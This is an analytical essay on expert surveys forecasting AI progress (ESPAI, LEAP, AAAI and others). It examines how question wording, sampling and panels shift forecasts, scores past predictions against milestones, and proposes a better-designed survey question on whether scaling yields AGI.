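The wording of these questions stayed the same, but AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organisers changed the order and flow of the questionnaire and recruited from more venues. New recruits should have affected answers to both kinds of question, so a more likely explanation is that the new order and flow changed what people had been thinking about just before they answered.

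Other answers barely changed. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. So the earlier dates given for HLMI in 2023 did not come from a general shift in how people answered the survey, although a median at a round number can stay the same when answers change slightly.

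### Changed minds or changed samples

Each ESPAI round goes to a new set of authors, so the average answer can change even if nobody changes their mind. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences in 2016. By 2022 those conferences had at least 8,500 authors, so most people eligible that year had not been eligible in 2016.

Suppose a survey includes only the 2016 respondents who had studied in Asia, who forecast HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America, who forecast it in 74. If the Asian group's share grows from 30% to 50%, the average forecast falls from 60.8 years to 52, although no individual's answer has changed.

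Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences had opinions very similar to everyone else's, so a change in the mix of respondents poorly explains a 13-year shift in 14 months. It could more easily have affected the comparison between 2016 and 2022, when the shift was small and the field was changing fast.

A panel avoids the problem by questioning the same people again. Where someone studied doesn't change between rounds, so it cancels out when analysts subtract a person's old answer from the new one. This also makes the estimate more precise. If σ is the spread of answers between people, n the number of people in each round, and ρ the correlation between a person's two answers, the standard error of the change in the average is

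SE = σ√(2/n) with different people in each round

SE = σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n) with the same people in both

Suppose a survey has two rounds of 49 people, the forecasts in each round have a standard deviation of 35 years, and the same people's answers in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the change between rounds is then about 7 years if each round surveys different people and 5 years if both survey the same people. The organisers would need 98 new people in each round to match the precision of a panel of 49, and even that panel could barely detect a change of ten years.

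### The researchers who answered in 2016 and 2019

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey. They heard from 84 and could match 49 to their earlier answers. They gave these people the original HLMI definition and the response format each had seen before. The year by which the panel gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years away to 57. The change was not statistically significant.

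People who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply. They made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who didn't. That would make the panel's dates later than the field's in both years, but it would bias the change between the two years only if the people who dropped out had changed their minds differently from those who stayed.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of authors, but gave them an easier target than the 2016 sample had. The new target was machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The new sample's 50% date was 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 sample, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that opinion was stable. But an easier target should come sooner, so if researchers were also becoming more cautious, as the panel's answers hint, the two changes could have cancelled out. AI Impacts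 considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own rounds because of such rewordings.

Forecasts for narrower achievements did move between 2016 and 2019. Zhang and colleagues report that the forecast date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller went from 2059 to 2034, and they suggest that advances in language models may explain the change. Grace and colleagues got 2049 from the same 2016 answers, presumably because they combined them differently. The drop was therefore 15 or 25 years, depending on which 2016 figure is used.

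Researchers moved their forecast for an AI-written bestselling novel at least 15 years earlier but left their forecast for general AI where it was, which is a little odd. On the construction view, they answered the general question from a vague sense of how far off general AI was, which news about novels didn't change. But HLMI requires machines to master even the hardest task, and someone who thinks that task is surgery or mathematics has no reason to expect HLMI sooner because they expect the novel sooner.

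For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts recontacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and gave them the questions they had seen before. Its page on the survey describes this matched panel but reports no results from it.

### LEAP's repeated question

The largest panel result comes from LEAP. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the organisers asked panelists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Panelists gave a probability for each level, and the organisers calculated each person's expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times:

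| | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

New recruits can't have caused these changes. The fixed date also helps rule out a habit of always thinking of great upheavals as decades away. Someone with that habit should have lowered their forecast slightly as 2040 came nearer, but experts and superforecasters raised theirs.

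Over the nine months, 15% of participants went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one, so the average rise is the net result of many opposite changes. If individual changes follow a bell curve, those shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 of a level. With around 200 experts, the average change would then have a standard error of about 0.06, which would make a rise of 0.20 hard to attribute to chance. It is less clear whether the rise is large, because nobody knows how the step from electricity to agriculture compares with the step from credit cards to electricity. The same answers can also be reported as a rise from 38% to 53% in the share of experts whose most likely level was "technology of the century", which sounds much more dramatic.

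One weakness of a panel is that answering surveys can change its members. LEAP's experts had been answering questions about AI every month. In the averaging model from the section on the three views, a question influences people less as they accumulate their own thoughts, so a panelist's forecast could move even if those thoughts still point to the same date. LEAP could measure this by asking new recruits and long-standing panelists the same question at the same time.

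### Comparing different surveys

Trends across surveys by different organisers are much harder to interpret. Even when the wording and survey period are the same, the results depend on who is invited. If Müller and Bostrom had repeated their survey without the attendees of AGI conferences, who predicted earlier dates than everyone else, the expected arrival of general AI would have seemed to move about a decade later.

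Müller and Bostrom also checked whether the highly cited authors who ignored their invitation thought differently. They put extra pressure on 17 of them, chosen at random, according to a review published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Two replied, both with dates earlier than the group's mean and median. Two answers can't show much, but if the non-respondents did think differently, a change in the response rate could also look like a trend. The review recommended repeating roughly the same survey every three to five years and trying hard to get more replies.

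Surveys that use the same term can still differ in almost everything else. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its forecasting exercise for 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI, 17 years earlier than the date from the 2023 ESPAI.

| | ESPAI, 2023 | AI Futures Project | How much such a difference has mattered elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
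| People | Authors at six AI venues | Participants in a forecasting exercise | 8 to 10 years between Müller and Bostrom's groups |
| Time | October 2023 | The exercise for 2025 | 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI |
| Event | Every task, better and more cheaply | Every cognitive task, better | Not measured |
| Format | Averaged curves from two formats | Median of each person's median date | 7 years between ESPAI's combined date and its fixed-probabilities date |

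Differences in the people, the time and the format could together account for 28 years or more, which exceeds the 17-year gap. The part due to the definition of the event could therefore be zero or even negative. It could also be the whole 17 years, if the two sets of people happened to think alike and the other differences were small. The two published dates are not enough to separate these four effects.

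Agreement between surveys is no easier to interpret. In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues noted that machine-learning researchers gave a median date of 2057, close to the 2061 Toby Walsh had found among AI experts, and concluded that the result was robust to surveying other kinds of expert. But Walsh had used Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition. If respondents took that difference seriously, Walsh's experts must have expected slower progress than Grace's, and the easier definition hid the disagreement.

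## Which wordings have come closest to what happened?

For the milestones AI has reached so far, ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format usually gave more accurate dates than its fixed-years format. This is weaker evidence for the format than it seems, because researchers underestimated progress in language and mathematics, so whichever format gave earlier dates was bound to look better. Specific questions have not clearly produced better forecasts than vague ones, but they have made it possible to see how wrong the forecasts were.

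Comparing forecasts with events is the strongest test of a wording because, unlike a split ballot, it can show which version came closer to what happened. But this only works for events that an observer can recognise and date. Nobody can yet score the dates forecast for HLMI or FAOL, so the evidence has to come from narrower questions.

### Milestones from 2016

AI Impacts published median answers in both formats for 32 narrow tasks from the 2016 survey. The earliest fixed-years date, ten years ahead, passed in the summer of 2026. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A task that an AI system has done was therefore feasible, but one that no system has done may have been feasible too, since perhaps no lab tried.

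Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged which tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. The table gives some of those tasks, plus two that AI has achieved since. Where the fixed-years respondents didn't give exactly 50% for one of their three dates, the year shown is a straight-line estimate between two of their answers.

| Task | Even chance, fixed probabilities | Even chance, fixed years | Achieved by |
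|---|---|---|---|
| Group images of unfamiliar kinds of object | 2021 | 2026 | February 2023 |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 2021 | 2026 | February 2023 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2026 | February 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2026 | Before 2026 | February 2023 |
| Explain a game-playing machine's moves to a layman | 2026 | About 2033 | February 2023 |
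| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2023 | 2036 | 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2051 | 2066 | 2026 |

The last column gives only the latest possible date, but that is enough to compare the formats. For the two tasks with dates of 2021 and 2026, the halfway point is 2024, so the fixed-probabilities date is closer no matter exactly when the tasks were achieved. The fixed-probabilities date is also closer for explaining moves, essays and the Putnam. Transcription is the exception, and Python is a tie.

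The Putnam date is inferred from AI's results on harder problems. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had scored 94% by September 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems. Systems that good should be able to match the best undergraduates. The question format hardly mattered here, since one format's forecast was 25 years too late and the other's was 40 years too late.

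### The trouble with counting only successes

Judging forecasts only by the tasks AI has achieved favours whichever question format gives higher probabilities. A fair comparison also counts the tasks AI has not achieved, and on those the fixed-probabilities format did worse.

Levermore scored all 32 tasks, using the fixed-probabilities answers because none of the fixed-years dates had arrived. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything gets 0.25. The respondents got 0.21. They had expected AI to achieve about nine of the tasks by then, and Levermore judged that it had achieved ten. Making every forecast 1.5 times further away would have raised the score to about 0.27, and making every forecast 1.5 times nearer would have raised it to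 0.29.

Those results suggest that the fixed-probabilities dates were about right on average in early 2023. They are weaker evidence that researchers knew which tasks would come first. A forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI had achieved, would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but the researchers showed little ability to tell early tasks from late ones. They did show some, because shuffling their forecasts at random among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31.

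The fixed-probabilities respondents gave eight tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by Levermore's cut-off, and AI had achieved four of them. The other four were playing Angry Birds, StarCraft 2 and Atari games to the required standard, and folding laundry. Levermore's general impression was that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

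For 24 of the tasks, the fixed-probabilities answers include a figure for exactly ten years, so the two formats can be compared on the same date. The fixed-years probability was lower for 15 of these tasks, the same for five and higher for four. When the medians are added up across all 32 tasks, the fixed-probabilities respondents expected AI to manage about 18 by 2026, and the fixed-years respondents about 13.

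On the ten tasks that Levermore counted as achieved, the fixed-probabilities answers for 2026 have a Brier score of about 0.15 and the fixed-years answers 0.26 (lower is better). But fixed-probabilities respondents also gave a 90% chance by 2026 both to handling telephone banking as well as human operators and to folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee. Fixed-years respondents gave 40% for banking and 55% for laundry. If neither task was feasible by the summer of 2026, the two formats score about the same once both tasks are included.

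No one has yet judged all 32 tasks as of 2026, and it is slightly too early to finish because the definition of "feasible" would count a task that AI first performs in spring 2027 as feasible in summer 2026. For the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues published one combined date each, with no results by format, so that test also remains to be done. One of those dates is 2028, for an even chance that AI can build from scratch a website that handles payments.

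### Forecasts about 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys have asked for forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue instead of judgements about feasibility. One was the forecasting exercise run by the website AI Digest, which produced the median HLMI date of 2030 in the previous section. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The research group Epoch AI later compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. LEAP's panel answered the last two questions in the table.

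| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
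| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest software task done with 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The median expert on LEAP gave the 14% in a wave that closed on 20 December 2025, and expected a score of 33% only by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A note below that post says the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and one more solution would have raised its score by about 7 points.

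In an earlier paper, from September 2025, the institute also found that superforecasters and specialists had underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (contest mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long texts).

The forecast of 3.4 hours went out of date even faster. The best result on METR's benchmark was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey on 20 April 2026. Before the survey closed, the best result had passed 3 hours, the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

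Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, reviewed these and other forecasts in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, AI experts somewhat less, and that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Other forecasts were accurate or too high. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was about 0.6%.

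### A Millennium Prize problem

Mathematics is the clearest example of how a question's exact terms affect its score. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In LEAP's second wave, experts gave the probability that, by 2040, AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them. The survey ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, with 277 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60%, with a quarter of experts at 81% or more and a quarter at 30% or less.

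In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems on the list. That meets LEAP's terms about fourteen years before the deadline. Because LEAP required only help from AI, nobody has to work out how much of the proof AI produced. Todd writes that AI also seems to have solved another of the seven problems in September, though formal validation of that result could take several years.

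Two other surveys asked about nearly the same event in stricter words.

| | Must AI work alone? | What it must do | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | No | Solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially | 60% by 2040 | Met |
| ESPAI | Yes, "without more input from humans" | Solve one problem from a list of long-standing ones, such as the Millennium problems | Even chance by 2050 in the 2023 survey | Met, on a plain reading |
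| Metaculus | Yes, "operating independently" | Settle a Millennium Prize problem and have a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof | Median of December 2035 | Open until a journal publishes an independent AI proof |

The Metaculus entry comes from *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), to which only 17 people had contributed. ESPAI's target doesn't depend on the Riemann hypothesis, because its list includes other old problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced AI solutions to well over a hundred open problems. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick from his own papers in two of them. ESPAI's wording allows an AI to use techniques from existing papers, since it rules out further human input only after someone has given the AI the list.

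ESPAI's forecast had become less accurate shortly before the event. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the newer 2024 round. Todd gives that round's median date for solving such a problem as about 2054, four years later than the 2023 median, despite a year of progress in between.

LEAP's 60% looks much the best of the three forecasts, partly because it asked for a probability by a distant date. Someone who gives 60% by 2040 can be almost as surprised by a proof in 2026 as someone who says 2050. If an expert spread that chance evenly, with the same risk of a solution in each remaining year, then the yearly rate is −ln(0.4)/15.3, or 0.06. Over the 1.2 years to November 2026, the chance is

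1 − e^(−0.06 × 1.2) ≈ 7%

By the same calculation, an expert who said 81% gave about a 12% chance of a proof this early, and one who said 30% gave about 3%. Todd, asked for a closer date, had given 7% by December 2027. Under LEAP's wording, the experts who said 81% score well, even though on this assumption their forecast made a proof this early unlikely.

### Better forecasts, or only ones that can be marked

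The FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right, but that isn't a good reason for organisers to replace questions about general AI with questions about benchmarks. LEAP's panel also forecast FrontierMath and did badly. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted 32% by the end of 2026. Most panelists predicted less, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. The two groups' forecasts differed greatly in quality, so the benchmark's precise definition can't have been what made the first group accurate.

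While AI Digest's survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. These errors may have partly cancelled out, which would help explain why the overall median was nearly exact.

A precise question can also mislead respondents if it contains an error. AI Digest gave a baseline of $4.7 billion for the three companies' revenue, but part of it dated from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, or 3.4 times the stated baseline. The same growth from the correct baseline would have given nearly $22 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. The baseline error could therefore account for roughly 40% of the forecast error,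 and the rest came from underestimating growth.

Vague questions have a different weakness, which is that they are hard to score. Levermore estimated that AI had achieved ten of the 2016 tasks, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. Respondents had expected about nine, so they were too optimistic if the true count was 7 and much too cautious if it was 15. AI Digest had a similar problem with four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI abolished one of the four risk categories in 2025, so that question could not be scored.

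No survey has yet asked one random half of its sample a loosely worded question and the other half a precise one about the same event, then compared the answers with the outcome. So far, the evidence supports only the modest claim that precise wording lets forecasters learn that they were wrong and find out why. Todd, for instance, realised that on some benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, and says the forecasts that followed were more accurate.

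### How a slow bias flatters one format

In the equation from the section on the three views, an answer is A = B(E) + W + ε. If the event happens T years after the survey, the average error is

A − T = [B(E) − T] + W

A forecast's error combines how wrong people's beliefs were with the shift that the wording added. Comparing forecasts with outcomes measures only the sum, so a wording can produce accurate forecasts because its distortion happens to cancel a mistaken belief.

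Suppose people expected an event to take 28 years and it happened after 20. If one question format takes 5 years off their answers and another adds 5, the answers would be 23 and 33 years. A neutral question would have produced answers of 28 years, matching what they believed.

| What people believed | Early format | Neutral question | Late format | Closest to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 years | 23 | 28 | 33 | Early format |
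| 12 years | 7 | 12 | 17 | Late format |

The neutral question is the only one that records what people think, but it does not come closest to what happened in either case. Which of the other two comes closest depends entirely on whether people's forecasts of progress were too slow or too fast.

This is why the table of achieved tasks can't show which ESPAI format is better. AI researchers underestimated progress in text, code and mathematics, and on those subjects the fixed-probabilities format usually came closer because it pulls dates earlier. Where they overestimated progress, as with Levermore's games and laundry, its earlier dates made the error worse. A format would have a good claim to be better if it came closer in both kinds of case, but so far neither has.

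The 32 tasks provide less evidence than they seem to, because their outcomes aren't independent. Language models improved at answering questions, writing essays and programming at about the same time, so those successes are closer to one surprise than to several. If progress stalls over the next decade, the fixed-years format could start to look like the better choice for equally accidental reasons.

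### What the record means for scaling

AAAI reported in March 2025 that 76% of respondents to its survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The field has tended to underestimate what AI would soon be able to do, which is a reason to give this doubt less weight, especially where it was based on expecting progress to slow soon. That same month, Todd predicted that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: larger training runs on text, reinforcement learning, more computing power spent on each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. All four have kept working so far.

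A respondent who counted all four as current approaches should probably be less doubtful now. One who took "scaling up" to mean only larger training runs has much less reason to change, because that person might have predicted that progress would come from the other three. People can be badly wrong about how fast progress would be but still right that it needed something new.

Good short-term forecasts are also weak evidence of who is right about the long term. Epoch AI compared AI Digest's respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups forecast the 2025 benchmarks about equally well. Those who expected HLMI later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If accuracy over one year can't distinguish people who expect general AI within five years from people who don't, it can't show whether scaling alone will produce general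 AI. The surprises of 2026 concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, and a researcher might reasonably doubt that the same methods will work as well where it can't.

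## How to write a better question

People usually sum up AAAI's result as "scaling up current approaches is unlikely to yield AGI". A survey organiser could make this a question with usable answers by defining the event, listing what counts as a current approach, and asking for probabilities in steps. Respondents would need several minutes to answer instead of a few seconds. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two wordings would take about 780 respondents.

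### A target that someone can check

LEAP's definition of AGI is fairly precise, but a vote of the panel decides whether a system meets it, so panelists have to forecast their colleagues' votes as well as progress in AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey sent to 1,090 people who work on machine learning or AI safety, of whom 10% replied. It defined AGI as an AI system better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. That definition is short and leaves out manual work such as plumbing, but nobody could say exactly when it had been met, because some people would count a system that proves hard theorems and others would wait for one that can run a laboratory.

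A test avoids most of these arguments. One possible version, called the work test here, uses O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. From the tasks in it that people can do entirely on a computer, a panel picks 200 at random, giving common occupations more weight. Experienced professionals and one AI system each do all the tasks. Judges who don't know whose work they are reading compare the results. The system passes if its work is at least as good as a typical professional's on 180 of the 200 tasks and costs no more.

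The weighting settles whether "most" refers to professions or to the people who work in them, a question that troubled Müller and Bostrom. Requiring one system for all 200 tasks rules out a collection of specialised machines.

A system slightly below the passing standard can still pass by luck. A system that could match professionals on 86% of all such tasks would reach 180 out of 200 about 6% of the time. If ten companies each entered a system like that, the chance that at least one passed would be nearly 50%. Requiring a pass on two separate draws of tasks would cut each company's chance to about 0.4%.

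### What counts as a current approach

A survey question can define a method as current if a general-purpose AI system available to customers by the end of 2026 relied on it. This works better than counting every method published by the date of the survey. Researchers were publishing work on symbolic AI in the 1950s, so under the publication test, a system built around hand-written rules would count as scaling up a current approach. The question can also list the main examples: larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing power used for each answer, and software that lets models use tools and work in teams.

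Companies don't disclose everything, so a method a lab was already using in private would count as a later method if it first appeared in a product in 2027. Someone would also have to decide whether a later method was necessary to pass the test or only helped. The developer could remove the method and repeat the test, but might refuse. The question therefore needs "impossible to tell" as a possible answer.

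LEAP is a good model for writing the list. In the panel's first wave, Murphy and colleagues asked an open question about the main cognitive limitations of AI systems, then used the replies to write the answer options for a question in the second wave. An organiser could likewise ask a few dozen researchers what they would call a current approach and build the list from their answers.

This list of current methods is broad, and respondents who took AAAI's "scaling up" to mean only larger training runs would have had something narrower in mind. A random half of the sample could therefore get a narrow list, with larger training runs as the only current method. If the different-events view is right about scaling, the two halves should give very different answers.

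### Asking in steps

Once respondents have read the test and the list, they get three short questions.

| Subject | Wording | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Date | What is the probability that an AI system will pass the work test by the end of 2040? | A percentage, or "no view" |
| Path | Suppose that a system has passed by then. How likely is it that it used only current methods, that it needed a later method, or that it is impossible to tell? | Three percentages that add up to 100% |
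| Little or no progress | Suppose that no system has passed by then. How likely is it that the best system can do at most ten more of the 200 tasks than the best system of 2026? | A percentage, or "no view" |

The last question includes a separate answer for people who expect AI to stall, whereas LEAP's slow scenario covered both a stall and modest progress. The "No view" option matters because people with no idea may otherwise write 50%, and analysts can't tell those answers from real forecasts of an even chance.

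Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 60% chance of passing the test by 2040. If it passes, she assigns 45% to current methods, 45% to a later method and 10% to "impossible to tell". If it doesn't, she assigns 25% to little or no progress and the other 75% to more progress than that. Multiplying the probabilities along each branch gives the overall probability of each of the five outcomes.

| Outcome by the end of 2040 | Calculation | Probability |
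|---|---|---|
| A pass with current methods | 0.60 × 0.45 | 27% |
| A pass that needed a later method | 0.60 × 0.45 | 27% |
| A pass, impossible to tell how | 0.60 × 0.10 | 6% |
| No pass, but clear progress | 0.40 × 0.75 | 30% |
| No pass, little or no progress | 0.40 × 0.25 | 10% |

She might well have ticked "unlikely" on AAAI's scale, since she gives current methods only a 27% chance. A colleague who puts the chance of a pass at 27%, and is certain that current methods would be responsible, might have ticked it too. The original question would then have grouped them together, even though she expects general AI and he doesn't, and he is far more confident that scaling would be the way to get there.

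Showing all five outcomes in one menu would be quicker, but it would push answers towards a pass. Three of the five are ways of passing, and people who are unsure tend to spread probability evenly over the options they see.

The path question concerns how general AI will arrive, but Sarma and colleagues describe the central dispute about scaling as whether scaling existing architectures would be "sufficient" to reach AGI. An approach can be sufficient without being the one that gets there first, so an organiser might also ask some respondents: "Suppose that no company uses any later method. What is the probability that a system will pass the work test by the end of 2040?"

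The researcher in the example should answer at least 27%, because current methods were enough in those cases, and no more than 60%, unless she thinks new methods would get in the way. If she expects new ideas mostly to speed up a success that was coming anyway, she might say 55%. Her view would then be that scaling is unlikely to work under one reading of AAAI's question and likely to work under the other.

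Analysts should multiply each person's probabilities before averaging. If one respondent gives 90% to a pass and 90% to current methods, and another gives 10% to each, their probabilities of a pass with current methods are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging first and then multiplying gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. People who give a pass no chance should skip the path question, but they should stay in the average as 0%. Dropping them would make the group look more confident in current methods than it is.

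### Trying the question out

In a cognitive interview, a respondent thinks aloud while answering, and the interviewer listens for misreadings. Grace and colleagues tested their new 2023 questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. For the work test, an interviewer would check whether people forget that the list includes reinforcement learning, or imagine a robot even though the tasks exclude physical work.

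A small number of interviews finds the common problems. If a share p of respondents would misread a question in some way, the chance that n interviews include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one person in five misreads a question, ten interviews have an 89% chance of including at least one person who does. If one in ten misreads it, the chance is only 65%, rising to 79% with 15 interviews. The chance of catching the misreading is lower, because interviewers also have to notice it.

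Respondents can misread a question even after careful testing. Murphy and colleagues vetted a LEAP question about AI tools in American schools, but panelists interpreted it in opposite ways, and the team dropped it from the analysis. LEAP also asks panelists to explain their forecasts in writing, and experts' explanations average 92 words. An organiser with less money could ask one respondent in ten for a one-sentence explanation, which would catch some of the misreadings that interviews had missed.

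Answers can also reveal problems with a question. When Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much of some input, such as funding, far more people than they expected answered exactly 0% or 100%. They suspected that some had misunderstood the question. Other respondents typed a calendar year, such as 2033, into a box meant for a number of years. Letting people enter a calendar year would prevent that mistake, and might also discourage them from habitually placing general AI a comfortable number of years away.

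Testing wordings on language models that play respondents is a risky substitute for interviews, because the models can exaggerate the effects of framing. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a repeat of a framing experiment with 400 simulated respondents per version, who read framed news stories about crime, terrorism, health care or an economic stimulus. Among people, the stories had shifted opinions on their own subject by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. When the language model Qwen played people with given demographic traits, the shift was 0.64. A more elaborate method reduced it to between 0.39 and 0.48, still several times the shift among people.

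The simulated respondents reproduced the pattern of which frames moved which opinions, with a correlation of about 0.85, so they might help an organiser choose which of ten draft wordings to test on people. But they would be a very poor guide to how many people to recruit, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A planner who believed an effect was five times its true size would recruit one twenty-fifth of the people required.

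### Several wordings at once

No single version of the question is neutral, so the survey needs at least two, assigned at random. Earlier sections suggest varying the response format and the length of the list of current methods. To vary the format, a random half of respondents could get a fixed-probabilities version with a box for "never". A few hundred respondents are too few to test many versions, so an organiser should vary only the one or two features that seem most likely to matter.

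The order of the three paths should vary from person to person. The order of the survey's topics should vary too, because people who have just answered questions about extinction may think differently about scaling.

It is best to leave out example numbers, including those that show respondents how to fill in a box. Baselines are harder to leave out because they give respondents accurate information. LEAP's survey shows historical figures where they exist, and panelists can answer by dragging points on a chart of them. Murphy and colleagues include this information to make forecasting less work. For the work test, an organiser could show the best score of 2026 to a random half of respondents. If the two halves answered differently, the cause might be anchoring or what respondents learned from the figure, but readers would at least know how much the figure changed the answers.

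AAAI let people choose which topics to answer questions on, so the people who answered its AGI questions were those who wanted to talk about AGI. Surveys can limit self-selection at no extra cost. Grace and colleagues gave most questions to random subsets of their sample. They also described the survey only vaguely in the invitations, so that people's views on its subject would have less influence on whether they took part.

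### How many people to ask

An organiser who wants to detect a difference d between two versions needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

people per version, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who give a certain answer under each version. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm, when there is really no difference, to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, which statisticians call 80% power. For shares of 55% and 45%, the bracket is 0.495, and n is 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390.

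| Difference, near 50% | People per version | Total for two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 95 | 190 |
| 13 points | 230 | 460 |
| 10 points | 390 | 780 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 3,120 |

If AAAI had split all 475 respondents in half, it could have reliably detected only differences of about 13 points or more. It would have had about a 60% chance of detecting a real 10-point difference. But fewer than 475 people answered about AGI. If the number was between 147 and 261, as turnout for other topics suggests, the smallest reliably detectable difference would have been between 17 and 23 points.

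Small samples can also make the effect of wording look larger than it is. With 73 people per version, the gap between two versions has to reach about 16 points to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 10 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by more than half.

Numerical answers help because analysts can compare average probabilities. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 10-point difference between the averages takes 2 × 30² × 7.84 / 10², or about 140 people per version. A 10-point change in an average probability isn't the same as a 10-point change in the share who doubt scaling, and may well be harder to cause. Still, reducing each forecast to "likely" or "unlikely" discards information.

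Comparing wording effects between groups takes a much larger sample than measuring a single effect. To find out whether a wording affects academics 10 points more than company researchers, an organiser needs four times as many people, or about 3,100 divided equally between the two groups. Few surveys of AI researchers have been that large.

Recruiting 780 people means writing to 5,200 working addresses at ESPAI's response rate of 15%, or 7,800 at a rate of 10%. Grace and colleagues tested payment on two small pilot groups. The group offered $50 replied at a substantially higher rate, so they offered everyone $50. Paying 780 people that amount would cost $39,000.

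### What to publish

The headline should give the range across wordings beside the median. For ESPAI in 2023 it could have read "2047 for all tasks (2040 or 2057, depending on the response format) and 2116 for all occupations". Grace and colleagues put both 2047 and 2116 in the summary at the top of their paper, but hardly any of the papers that Adamczewski checked quoted both. Putting them in a single phrase would make it a little harder to quote only one.

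The exact question should appear next to the answer, because if specialists can mix up the definitions, journalists will too. In their 2026 review for RAND, for example, Sarma and colleagues compare ESPAI's date for full automation of labor with its date for HLMI, but they quote Müller and Bostrom's less demanding definition of HLMI. They also write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment, although ESPAI asked only about feasibility. Both mistakes make the 69-year gap between the two dates look more reasonable than it is.

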